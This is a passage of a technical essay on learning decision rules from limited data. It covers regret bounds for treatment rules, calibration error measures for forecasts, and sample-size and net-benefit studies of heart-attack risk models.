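The bound holds without assuming anything about how smoothly the effect of treatment varies with the features. For weighted sums, v is the number of features plus one, so going from ten features to twenty takes only about 1.9 times as much data to keep the same bound. If the planner can choose freely in each of the 1,024 groups, v is 1,024 instead of 11, and with 10,000 patients √(v/n) is 0.32 instead of 0.033. The theorem does not give a value for C, so these figures show how the bound scales but not how large the regret is.

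The guarantee is also limited because it compares the chosen rule only with the best rule in its class. Suppose a drug raises survival by 10 percentage points for the fifth of patients with the lowest blood pressure and the fifth with the highest, and lowers it by 10 points for everyone else. Treating exactly the patients who benefit would raise overall survival by 4 points. A rule with a single cutoff can raise it by at most 2 points, by treating only one of the two groups. More data cannot recover the other 2 points, and the theorem's regret does not include them.

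Tetenov replies that comparing with the best of all conceivable rules is unreasonable for public policy. A government has to explain who qualifies for a programme, and may have limited places or need to avoid rules that treat the rich but not the poor. This argument works well for a job-training scheme but is weaker for a clinician who can consider each patient individually, since the missing 2 points are then avoidable deaths.

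His example is a study of 11,204 adults who applied for job training, two thirds of whom were randomly assigned to it. The rules use years of education and previous earnings. Gains are measured in earnings over 30 months, minus an average cost of $774 per person assigned.

| Rule | Share assigned to training | Estimated gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, linear regression | 96% | $466 |
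| Direct search, one cutoff per feature | 83% | $687 |
| Direct search, weighted sum | 90% | $712 |
| Plug-in, kernel estimate | 69% | $1,257 |

The direct searches did better than the linear regression, which recommended training for nearly everyone. The kernel estimate appears to do far better still, but the same applicants served both to choose the rules and to estimate the gains. This favours flexible methods, and the kernel estimate is the most flexible. Even for the weighted sum, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $107 to a gain of $1,532.

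Hospital records are harder to use than a trial because doctors chose the treatments, so the probability of receiving each one is unknown. Athey and Wager's *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) handles this case by estimating both the outcomes and the treatment probabilities from the data. The best possible regret bound again scales with √(v/n). *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) extends the approach to more than two treatments and improves the constant in the bound.

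Athey and Wager also consider decision trees, which ask a short series of questions about the patient. *Matching-Based Policy Learning* (2024) states that the VC dimension of these trees roughly doubles with each extra level of questions but grows only with about the logarithm of the number of features. The same paper proposes a method that compares each patient with similar patients who received the other treatment. Its guaranteed rate is slightly worse than Athey and Wager's, but it did better in simulations and on real data, especially when the sample was small or some patients were very unlikely to receive one of the treatments.

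## Calibrated forecasts: what is gained and lost by asking for less than the full conditional probability

Searching for a simple treatment rule takes less data because the planner compares her results only with those of other simple rules. A forecaster also needs less data if she promises only calibration, rather than the true probability for every case. Calibration means, for example, that the event happens in 20% of the cases with a forecast of 20%.

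### Two calibrated rain forecasters

In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on half of the days and 80% on the rest. It rains on 20% of the days with the lower forecast and 80% of the days with the higher one. A user carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50%, and gets 1 if her choice matches the weather and 0 if not. She is right on 80% of days.

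She also has no swap regret, meaning she could not gain by consistently replacing one action with another. If she left the umbrella at home on every day when she would have carried it, she would be right on only 20% of those days instead of 80%. The same holds for any user of calibrated forecasts. If an action is best when the chance of rain is 20%, no other action does better over all the days with that forecast, because it rains on exactly 20% of them. Conversely, Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that if no user who trusts the forecasts has swap regret, the forecasts are calibrated.

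Suppose another forecaster in the same town says 50% every day. It rains on half of all days, so these forecasts are calibrated too, and no user has swap regret. But the user with the umbrella is right only half the time, whatever she does. A user who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10% loses nothing, because she would carry it every day with either forecaster.

### Miscalibration and lost information

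Regret against the true probability η(x) therefore has two parts. Let c(p) be the fraction of cases with forecast p in which the event happens. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that a user who sees only the forecast can do no better than compare c(p) with her threshold. This divides her regret into

- miscalibration regret, which she suffers by acting on p instead of c(p);
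- lost-information regret, which she suffers by acting on c(p) instead of η(x).

Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the second part grouping regret, because it comes from giving the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities.

For a user with threshold t and stakes s, miscalibration regret is exactly s × |c(p) − t| if p and c(p) are on opposite sides of the threshold, and zero otherwise. Miscalibrated forecasts can therefore be harmless. In an example from Hu and Wu (2024), *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, it rains on 20% of the days when the forecast is 40% and on 80% of the days when it is 60%. A user with a 50% threshold makes the same choices as she would with the correct numbers.

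Lost-information regret depends on how η(x) varies among the cases with the same forecast. Suppose c(p) is below t, so the user does not act. She loses s × (η(x) − t) in each case where η(x) is above the threshold, and nothing in the others. The average of the positive part of η(x) − t is half of

(average of |η(x) − t|) − (t − c(p)).

The average distance |η(x) − t| is at most the root-mean-square distance, which is √(V + (t − c(p))²), where V is the variance of η(x) among these cases. Therefore

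lost-information regret ≤ (s/2) × (√(V + (t − c(p))²) − (t − c(p))).

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove a lower limit, s × (V − c(p)(t − c(p))), which applies whenever it is positive. The table shows both limits for the days with a 20% forecast and a user who is rewarded for being right (t = 0.5 and s = 2).

| True chance of rain on days with a 20% forecast | Variance V | Lower limit | Regret | Upper limit |
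|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 35%, equally often | 0.0225 | 0 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 0% on three days in four, 80% on the other | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 0% on four days in five, 100% on the other | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Lost information does the most harm when c(p) equals the threshold, as it does for the forecaster who always says 50%. If the true chance of rain is always either 20% or 80%, V is 0.09 and the user's regret is 0.3, the largest regret possible with that variance.

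### Which part suffers from the curse of dimensionality

Correcting miscalibration involves only one variable, the forecast, however many features went into it. Suppose a forecaster has a complicated formula with ten features. She rounds its output to 20 values, collects 2,000 new cases and replaces each value with the frequency of the event among the cases that received it. With about 100 cases per value, the corrected forecasts differ from the true frequencies by at most 0.05 on average. She need not assume η is smooth, and the calculation would be the same with a thousand features.

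Recovering the lost information requires estimating how η(x) varies among cases with the same forecast, which is the original estimation problem. In the construction with hidden bumps and dents around 50%, a forecaster who always says 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, so nearly all of the regret comes from lost information. No method can reduce that regret quickly, because no method can locate the bumps and dents from the data.

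Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pre-trained language models on detecting hate speech in 14 collections of text, using 11 thresholds. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from forecasts to frequencies, improved decisions more than any of four other recalibration methods. Methods that also used the text itself, such as retraining the last layer of the model, improved decisions more than recalibration could. They also took far more computing time, in one case about ten million times as much as isotonic regression.

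Estimates of the two parts of regret, miscalibration and lost information, could predict these gains in advance. The miscalibration estimate explained 88% of the variation in the gain from isotonic regression. The lost-information estimate explained only about half of the variation in the additional gain from the more demanding methods, partly because it is the midpoint between a lower and an upper limit, and the true regret can lie anywhere between them. Retraining the last layer also tended to gain more than this estimate, which captures only part of the variation in η(x).

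### Expected calibration error and calibration decision loss

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average of |p − c(p)| over all cases. The forecaster who says 40% and 60% when the frequencies are 20% and 80% has an ECE of 0.2, although the user with a 50% threshold loses nothing from the miscalibration.

Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that any user with utilities between 0 and 1 could gain from replacing each forecast p with c(p). In the same example, suppose a user can bet on rain, bet on dry weather, or take a safe payment of slightly more than 0.6. A bet pays 1 if it is right and 0 if not. With forecasts of 40% and 60%, neither bet seems worth more than 0.6, so she always takes the payment. With the correct numbers she would bet every day and win 80% of the time, so she loses almost 0.2 a day on average.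 Each unit of stakes loses at most 0.2 on half of the days, and a user's stakes add up to at most 2, so no user can lose more than 0.2 a day on average.

This user has no swap regret in the strict sense. She takes the same action every day, so she can only swap it for another action every day, which wins half the time. Under the CDL, she can respond differently to 40% and 60%. The distinction between swap regret and the CDL disappears when we take the maximum over all users, because we can offer two almost identical payments, one that looks slightly better at 40% and one that looks slightly better at 60%.

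The two measures are related by

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper limit follows from the general regret inequality, with c(p) in place of the true probability. The L1 distance between a forecast of p and a frequency of c(p) is 2 × |p − c(p)|, which averages 2 × ECE. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) states the limit without the factor of 2, but the factor is necessary. In the earlier example of a 50% forecast for an event with a true probability of 60%, the ECE is 0.1, but a user who guesses the outcome can lose 0.2.

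The lower limit comes from a user who chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and receives 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. If she trusts the forecast p, her best choice is a = p. Choosing c(p) instead would gain her exactly (p − c(p))² on average. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) also describes this construction. The CDL is therefore at least the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the average gap.

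The CDL can be close to this lower limit. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly over 100 values between 0 and 90%, and all of them are 10 percentage points too low. The ECE is 0.1. A user with a 50% threshold makes mistakes only when the forecast is between 40% and 50%, which happens on about one day in nine. She loses 0.1 on average on those days, so her average loss over all days is about 0.01, and no other user can lose much more. Hu and Wu use an example of this kind to show that the ECE can greatly overstate the harm from miscalibration.

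A user who knows roughly how large the miscalibration is may do better with a different threshold. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) discuss a treatment with a 5% threshold and a patient with a forecast of 4%. If forecasts can be off by 10 percentage points, the true frequency for such patients is between 0 and 14%. Withholding treatment could then lose up to 9 points times the stakes, while giving it could lose at most 5. They show that the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret can differ from the usual one when the harms of the two mistakes are unequal enough.

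### Why a sample cannot reveal the decision loss

Anyone checking a forecaster has only a finite list of forecasts and outcomes. Bairaktari and colleagues show that the CDL of this list can be large even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and every forecast equals the true probability. Each forecast then appears only once in the sample, so its observed frequency is 0 or 100%. The user with the squared payoff seems to lose at least 1/9, and about 0.24 on average, however large the sample is.

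The same list could have come from a forecaster whose tiny differences between forecasts determine the weather. The obstacle is the one that makes estimation impossible when η can change arbitrarily fast, except that the only feature here is the forecast. Bairaktari and colleagues conclude that no measure can do both of the following:

- limit the swap regret of every user who acts on the exact forecasts;
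- go to zero on large samples from every calibrated forecaster.

Some measures avoid the problem by changing gradually with the forecasts, but a low value does not ensure that users make good decisions. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says 50.01% on the half of days when it never rains and 49.99% on the half when it always rains. Moving each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make them calibrated, so a gradual measure is close to zero, but a user with a 50% threshold is wrong every day. If forecasts are within ε of being calibrated on average, adding the right amount of random noise leaves an ECE and a CDL of order √ε, and no method that processes each forecast separately can guarantee a better order. In this example, the noise makes the two forecasts almost indistinguishable, so the user is right about half the time.

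A simpler remedy is for the checker to round each forecast down to a multiple of 1/m, and for users to round the same way before acting. Rounding can add an error of up to 1/m. Sampling adds an error of order √(m/n), because the n cases are spread over about m values. Setting m to about n^(1/3) balances the two errors and gives an error of order n^(−1/3), the same rate as cell averaging with one feature. With 8,000 cases, the checker would use 20 values, and halving the error would take 64,000 cases.

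### A faster measure

The soft-binned calibration decision loss, or SCDL, which Bairaktari and colleagues propose, almost reaches the rate n^(−1/2). They compute it as follows:

1. Choose a number m and move each forecast at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. With m = 8, a forecast of 30% becomes 25% with probability 0.6 and 37.5% with probability 0.4.
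2. For each possible threshold, add up the losses from rounded forecasts whose observed frequency is on the other side of it, ignoring gaps of up to about 1/m. Keep the largest total.
3. Repeat this for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and take the larger of the total and 1/m each time. The SCDL is the smallest of these numbers.

Considering one threshold at a time is enough to determine the CDL to within a factor of 2. If users round the forecasts at random in the same way before acting, no user's swap regret is more than four times the SCDL.

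This measure converges faster because most sampling errors do not affect a given user. The observed frequency for each rounded forecast is off by about √(m/n), but this matters to a user only if the forecast is within about that distance of her threshold. Only about a √(m/n) share of forecasts are that close, so the total error is about m/n instead of √(m/n). With m = √n, both this error and the rounding error are about 1/√n. For a calibrated forecaster, the SCDL of a sample is at most of order n^(−1/2) × log n. For any other forecaster, it differs from the true SCDL by at most of order n^(−1/2) × (log n)^(3/2). No measure that protects every user can go to zero faster than n^(−1/2), even if users may change how they respond to the forecasts.

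Because of the logarithm, n^(−1/2) × log n would be smaller than n^(−1/3) only above about 24 million cases if the constants were equal. Simulations with 1,000 cases were more encouraging, since the SCDL varied less between samples than the three rival measures in three of four settings. But the measures have different scales, and the SCDL is usually smaller. In one of those three settings, its standard deviation was 17% of its average, compared with 13% for the binned ECE.

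### Calibration within groups

Calibration alone is too weak a requirement, since a forecaster who always says 50% can satisfy it. A stronger requirement is calibration within groups. When the forecast is 20%, it should rain on 20% of days in coastal towns and also on 20% of days in inland towns. Researchers call this multicalibration when there are many groups, which may overlap. Rothblum and Yona point out that multicalibration prevents forecasts from leaving members of a group worse off than if the user had ignored the forecasts.

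Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose a simple version that divides the feature space into regions and replaces each forecast with the frequency among cases with the same forecast in the same region. If the frequencies are exact, this never gives a user less utility than ordinary recalibration. It needs more data, because the forecaster must have enough cases for every combination of region and forecast. With 20 forecast values and two regions, 4,000 cases give about 100 per combination. If ten features are split into three bands each and each of the 59,049 resulting cells is a region, the forecaster would need 118 million cases for the same number per combination.

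Overlapping groups need much less data. If the forecaster groups patients by two features at a time, ten features in three bands each give 405 groups. With 20 forecast values, there are 8,100 combinations of group and forecast value. If a million cases spread evenly, each combination contains about 5,600 of them, compared with 17 in each of the 59,049 cells. With 95% probability, all 8,100 observed frequencies are then within 3.4 percentage points of the true ones. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that makes forecasts with this kind of guarantee, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The average error in each group falls like one over the square root of the number of cases in it, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

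But a forecast can be calibrated within groups and still miss patterns that the groups don't capture. In the earlier example, where deaths occur exactly when an odd number of 20 features are present, a forecast of 50% for everyone is calibrated within every group defined by up to 19 of the features. Someone who predicts outcomes from this forecast is right half the time, while someone who knew η would always be right.

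### Competing with a class of rival rules

The forecaster can also choose a class of rules that her users should be able to match, where each rule picks an action from the features, such as "treat if blood pressure is below a cutoff". An omnipredictor for that class is a forecaster whose users each do at least about as well as the best rule in the class for their own utilities. Gopalan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022.

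According to Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, two conditions are enough when a user's loss depends linearly on the outcome, as it always does for a yes-or-no event. The forecasts must be calibrated, and they must be multiaccurate. For a choice between treating and not treating, multiaccuracy means that the average forecast equals the true frequency among the patients whom a rival rule would treat, and also among those it would not. The argument has three steps:

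1. Because the forecasts are calibrated, a user who follows them gets, on average, the utility that they lead her to expect.
2. According to the forecasts, her action is at least as good for every patient as the rival rule's action.
3. Because the forecasts are multiaccurate, they also predict the rival rule's average utility correctly.

Her true utility is therefore at least as high as it would be under the rival rule. If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up to a small regret. The features matter only through the rival rules, so the sample size needed depends on how rich the class of rival rules is rather than on the number of features.

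Searching directly for a treatment rule involves a similar tradeoff, but the resulting rule fits only one set of utilities. An omnipredictor works for every user, including those whose utilities the forecaster does not know, but its guarantee is still limited by the class of rules. For the drug that helps only patients with very low or very high blood pressure, an omnipredictor for rules with a single cutoff guarantees only the gain from treating one of the two groups.

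Users of numerical forecasts, like the café with its uncertain demand, often have losses that are not linear in the outcome. Until 2025, the sample sizes known to be enough for such losses grew exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted regret, and the results covered only convex losses. With growth like e^(1/ε), for example, cutting the regret from 0.1 to 0.05 would take about 22,000 times as much data. Lu and colleagues prove that the sample size need only grow as a power of 1/ε, for any loss that changes at a limited rate with the outcome.

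They also strengthen the promise by letting a user compare her results with a rival rule's separately for each action the forecasts led her to take, with a different rival for each action if she likes. Decision swap regret is their term for how much better she would have done by following the rivals. They can guarantee that it is low without making the forecasts fully calibrated, because the forecasts only need to be right on average within groups of cases defined by the actions of the user and her rivals.

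### Many possible outcomes

With many possible outcomes, calibration becomes difficult again, because a forecast is now a list of probabilities. If a forecaster rounds each probability to a multiple of 5%, the number of possible forecasts is

- 21 with two outcomes,
- 10,626 with five,
- about 10 million with ten.

Checking each of the ten million forecasts against 100 cases would take a billion cases. A forecaster could avoid this by always reporting the overall frequency of each outcome, which is easy to estimate, but a doctor would learn nothing from that about the individual patient.

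In online calibration, the forecaster makes a sequence of forecasts of yes-or-no events, and an adversary who knows her method chooses the outcomes. If her method is deterministic, the adversary can make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or less and keep it dry otherwise, which gives an ECE of at least 0.5. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can reach an ECE of order n^(−1/3) after n rounds, so an ECE of ε takes about ε^(−3) rounds.

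For yes-or-no events, protecting users is easier than making the ECE small. Hu and Wu give an algorithm whose expected CDL is of order n^(−1/2) × log n. Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no algorithm can make the ECE fall faster than n^(−0.472), which is a slower rate.

With K outcomes, Foster and Vohra's method needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with K. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Peng found in 2025 that needs about K^(1/ε²) rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. For a fixed ε this is a power of K, but the exponent is about 100 when ε = 0.1. Peng also proved that every method needs at least K^(c × log(1/ε)) rounds in the worst case, for a constant c, so no polynomial in K and 1/ε is enough. Fishelson and colleagues strengthen this bound by showing that the number of rounds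 must grow exponentially with a power of 1/ε when there are enough outcomes.

These lower bounds rule out a method that is efficient for every number of outcomes, but they imply little for a problem with few outcomes, such as ten stages of a disease. The exponent in the theorem of Fishelson and colleagues depends on the number of outcomes only through the fourteenth root of that number, which is 2 for 16,384 outcomes. The bounds also assume an adversary, whereas a hospital's patients may come from a fairly stable population.

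Users who need only one number do not face this difficulty. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) gives an online algorithm for forecasting a single quantile, such as the 75% quantile of the café's demand. Its average swap regret falls like n^(−1/2) × log n, even though demand can take any value in a range.

A forecaster who must report all the probabilities can instead limit the guarantee to a list of users. Noarov and colleagues observe that a user has no swap regret if, for each of her actions, the forecasts are right on average over the cases in which she takes it. For 1,000 users with five actions each, this requires 5,000 conditions, rather than one for each of ten million possible forecasts. The computation grows polynomially with the number of users and outcomes, but users not on the list have no guarantee.

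## Predicting death after a heart attack: the measured cost of a small sample

A hospital with 1,000 patient records cannot use a worst-case rate to calculate how much its own patients lose from the small sample. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, estimated this loss using data from GUSTO-I, a trial that compared clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. The data cover 40,830 patients, of whom 7.0% died within 30 days. The researchers drew 1,000 of these patients at random, of whom 6.7% had died, and built a risk model from those records alone.

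The model is a logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds of death, ln(η/(1 − η)), are a weighted sum of the features, including age, blood pressure, pulse and signs of heart failure. The forecaster estimates only ten weights and a constant, so she needs far less data than for cell averaging, but she cannot detect patterns that the formula excludes. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also used the LASSO, a penalty that shrinks the weights and sets some of them to zero.

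### Net benefit

They judged the model by its net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. Suppose the authors of a guideline want to give a more aggressive treatment to patients whose 30-day risk of death is above 2%. By Pauker and Kassirer's rule, this threshold means that the benefit of treating one patient who would have died (a true positive) equals the harm of treating 49 patients who would not (false positives). For a threshold z,

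net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × z/(1 − z),

and z/(1 − z) is 1/49 at the 2% threshold. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.067 − 0.933/49, or about 0.048. This is as good as treating 480 true positives among 10,000 patients and nobody else. A true positive is not necessarily a life saved, since the treatment may fail.

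Treating a patient with true risk η adds (η − z)/(1 − z) to the total net benefit, so net benefit is the expected utility of a user with threshold z and stakes of 1/(1 − z), or 1.02 here. The net benefit that doctors lose by acting on wrong estimates is that user's average regret.

### Estimating the loss without knowing the truth

The expected value of perfect information is the net benefit that doctors could expect to gain if they knew the correct model. Nobody knows it, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues considered the range of models that the 1,000 records leave plausible. They generated these models with the bootstrap, a method that imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the old one:

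1. Fit the model to the 1,000 patients and record each patient's predicted risk.
2. Draw 1,000 patients from the same records with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat the whole model-building procedure on this new sample, and treat the resulting risks as the correct ones.
4. Use these risks to calculate the net benefit, among the original patients, of treating everyone, of following the original model and of following the correct risks.
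5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times and average each net benefit.
6. Find the best strategy available without the correct risks, which is to treat nobody, treat everyone or follow the original model. Subtract its average net benefit from that of following the correct risks.

Suppose the original model gives a patient a risk of 1.5% and the refitted model gives 3%. A doctor who follows the original model withholds the treatment and loses (0.03 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.01.

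The procedure is Bayesian because it treats each refitted model as a random draw from the models that are plausible given the data. Its result is an average over these models, whereas Manski's maximum regret is a worst case.

### What the doctors lost

| Strategy, with a 2% threshold | Expected net benefit | Gain over treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.0478 | 0 |
| Follow the model built from 1,000 patients | 0.0484 | 0.0006 |
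| Follow the correct model | 0.0489 | 0.0011 |

The small sample causes an expected loss of 0.0005 in net benefit. Per 10,000 patients, the fitted model's gain is equivalent to avoiding about 290 unnecessary treatments and the correct model's gain to avoiding about 540, so estimation error loses nearly half of what a model could add. But the loss is only 1% of the total net benefit, because the average risk is well above 2% and treating everyone is already the right decision for most patients.

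The loss is also much smaller than the errors in the predicted risks. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, fitted models with seven features to samples from GUSTO-I. They used a similar bootstrap to measure how far a patient's predicted risk typically moves when the model is refitted to a new sample:

| Patients | Deaths | Average change in predicted risk |
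|---|---|---|
| 300 | 21 | 3.0 percentage points |
| 752 | 53 | 1.9 points |
| 40,830 | 2,851 | 0.27 points |

The change shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2), as expected with a fixed number of weights. For 1,000 patients, this rate implies a change of about 1.6 points. Errors of that size could cause a user with stakes of 1.02 an average loss of up to about 0.017, more than thirty times the loss that Sadatsafavi and colleagues found. Their loss is smaller because most errors leave a patient on the same side of the threshold. The comparison is rough because the two models use different features.

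Sadatsafavi and colleagues repeated the calculation for samples of different sizes. With 250 patients, the fitted model was typically no better than treating everyone at a threshold of 1% or 2%, although the correct model would have been better. With 500 patients, this was still true at the 1% threshold. With all 40,830 patients, the expected loss at the 2% threshold was below 0.00001, and the correct model would have gained 0.4% more than the fitted one. They suggest that a loss about as large as the fitted model's gain indicates substantial uncertainty. The model built from 1,000 patients was close to that point, since the correct model would have gained 87% more.

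### The value of more patients

Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024), in *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*, estimated how much of the loss could be recovered by collecting more records. As before, they treated a refitted model as the truth. They simulated new patients from this "true" model, added them to the original 1,000, fitted a new model to the combined data and calculated the net benefit of following the new model. The value of the new sample is the average improvement in net benefit over 100,000 repetitions.

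Their example again starts from 1,000 GUSTO-I patients, but with a 1% threshold, which makes one true positive worth 99 false positives. To make the results easier to interpret, they multiplied them by 800,000, roughly the number of heart attacks in the United States each year.

| Additional patients | Additional true positives per year | Or unnecessary treatments avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
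| 1,000 | 39 | 3,881 |
| 16,000 | 82 | 8,141 |
| Unlimited | 89 | 8,761 |

Adding 1,000 patients to the sample recovers 44% of the loss, and adding another 15,000 recovers a further 48%. To decide how many to add, a planner would subtract the cost of the study from the value of the sample, as *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) sets out. She would pay for the study once, but the benefit would recur each year that doctors used the model.

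A similar calculation applies to testing an existing model on a new population. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) calculate how much a test of a given size would improve the decision about whether to use the model there.

### Rules for choosing a sample size

Researchers usually choose a sample size by other means. Safari and colleagues compared their results with three criteria developed by Riley and others. The criterion for the overall death rate required 2,013 patients, the one for the calibration of the forecasts required 610, and the one for how well the model ranks patients required 106, so meeting all three would take 2,013. The value of further data was still rising steeply at that point and levelled off only above about 4,000. The criteria cannot reflect this because they do not account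 for the treatment threshold.

An older rule of thumb requires ten events per variable, which here means ten deaths for each weight the researcher considers. With ten weights, the rule requires 100 deaths, or about 1,500 heart attack patients. The GUSTO-I sample of 1,000 had 67 deaths, or 6.7 per variable.

According to *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* (Ogundimu, Altman and Collins, 2016), the rule comes from simulations that used only 673 patients and a single model with seven predictors. Those simulations tested the accuracy of the model's weights rather than its forecasts. Ogundimu and colleagues ran their own simulations with the records of about two million British patients, using Cox regression, which is related to logistic regression but models the time until an event. When the model included rare yes-or-no features, such as kidney disease, it needed at least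 20 events per variable. With twelve features and two events per variable, the fitting algorithm found a solution in 7 of 1,000 samples.

More flexible methods need more data. van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, compared logistic regression with decision trees, support vector machines, neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees. They used three groups of patients:

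- 1,282 with head and neck cancer (7 predictors),
- 1,731 with traumatic brain injury (10 predictors),
- 3,181 with minor head injury (12 predictors).

They copied each group 6 to 20 times to make larger artificial populations, generated new outcomes from models fitted to those populations, and applied each method to samples of increasing size. Logistic regression became stable at about 20 to 50 events per variable, while the support vector machines, neural networks and random forests were still unstable above 200.

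These results concern discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients, rather than L1 error or regret. Van der Ploeg and colleagues measured it by the chance that a patient with the event has a higher forecast than a patient without it. Halving every forecast would not change this measure, but a doctor with a 2% threshold would stop treating everyone whose forecast had been between 2% and 4%. They called a method unstable when it ranked the patients in its own sample noticeably better than new ones. Random forests were the most unstable, yet they ranked new patients about as well as logistic regression did. A forest's performance on its own data is therefore misleading, but the study does not show that its forecasts for new patients are worse than those of logistic regression.

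More recent methods still give very different estimates of how many patients a model needs. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) applied many of them to three realistic cases. For a logistic regression with ten predictors and an event rate of 6.3%, the recommended samples ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients. Machine learning methods needed five to ten times as many on average.

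The methods disagree partly because they have different goals. Some are designed to give good performance on average over possible samples, while others are designed to give it in, say, 80% of samples. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) points out that the calculations in current use target only the average. But even methods with the same goal can disagree. Two programs calculated the sample size needed for a calibration slope of at least 0.9 in most samples, which means that the forecasts exaggerate differences between patients' log-odds at most slightly. One gave 940 patients and the other 3,510. Both programs simulate patients, and their answers depend on the assumptions used in the simulation.

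### When the formula is wrong

The expected value of perfect information, 0.0005, includes the loss from the noise of a small sample but not from the bias of a wrong formula, because the "correct" risks in step 3 of the bootstrap come from another logistic regression with the same candidate features. If diabetes raised the risk of death only in older patients, for example, every refitted model would miss this pattern in the same way. With enough data, the estimated loss would be zero even though all the models were wrong. Sadatsafavi and colleagues accept that the formula is unlikely to be exactly right, and they advise caution when applying the method to machine learning.

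Measuring how large this bias can be requires a case where the true risks are known. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, created such cases from the records of 217,216 British patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack or a related condition, of whom 6.3% died there. They fitted a model with ten predictors to all the records, treated its predictions as the true risks and simulated deaths from them. They then fitted several methods to samples of these patients and measured the average absolute difference between estimated and true risk, which is half the L1 error. The table gives the median of this average over 1,000 samples, in percentage points. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

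| How the true risks were generated | Fitted method | 1,182 patients | 15,105 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic formula | Logistic regression | 1.56 | 0.41 |
| Logistic formula | Boosting | 2.81 | 1.76 |
| Formula with interactions between all pairs of features | Logistic regression without interactions | 2.83 | 2.35 |
| Formula with interactions between all pairs of features | Boosting | 3.06 | 2.15 |

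About 13 times as much data cuts the error of logistic regression by roughly three quarters when the fitted formula is correct, but by only 17% when it is wrong. With the wrong formula, most of the remaining 2.35 points are bias, which the bootstrap cannot detect because all the refitted models share it. Boosting can learn the interactions, but it needed about 8,000 patients to do even slightly better than the wrong formula. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues did not calculate net benefit, so the table does not show how much these errors would worsen decisions.

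The study also tested a formula by Riley and others for the sample size that logistic regression needs to reach a given average error. Under this formula, halving the error takes about 3.6 times the data, while keeping the same error with 20 weights instead of 10 takes only 1.9 times the data. Logistic regression thus avoids the curse of dimensionality, but in exchange it has a bias that more data cannot remove.

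A forecaster can often reduce the bias by using a slightly more flexible formula. In a second set of simulations, based on 54,081 patients with heart failure and 17 predictors, the true log-odds followed curves instead of straight lines. With 10,448 patients, logistic regression with straight lines had an average error of 4.0 points, while a version with curves and 44 weights reduced it to 1.5 points.

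Random forests did badly for a different reason. They estimated a patient's risk as the share of trees that predicted death. When deaths are rare, most trees predict survival for nearly every patient, so most of the forecasts were exactly zero. The average error was still at least 3 points with 15,105 patients.

### Uncertainty about individual patients

A model can be useful on average and still give unreliable risks for individuals. Riley and Collins used a sample of 752 GUSTO-I patients, which met the minimum sample size under the criteria of the time. They found that a patient with a predicted risk of 40% could easily have received anything from 20% to 60% from a model fitted to another sample. With default software settings, a random forest's predictions moved by 4.7 percentage points on average between samples. Limiting each tree to three levels of splits reduced this to 1.9 points,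 the same as for logistic regression with the LASSO.

More data reduces this kind of uncertainty but not the uncertainty that comes from how researchers build the model. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, studied models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They defined 594 ways of building such a model by varying the statistical method, how the features were measured and which hospital (in Leuven, Rome or Malmö) supplied the data. They fitted each one to 100 random samples of synthetic patients based on real records, which gave 59,400 models, and compared the models' predictions for the same 100 patients.

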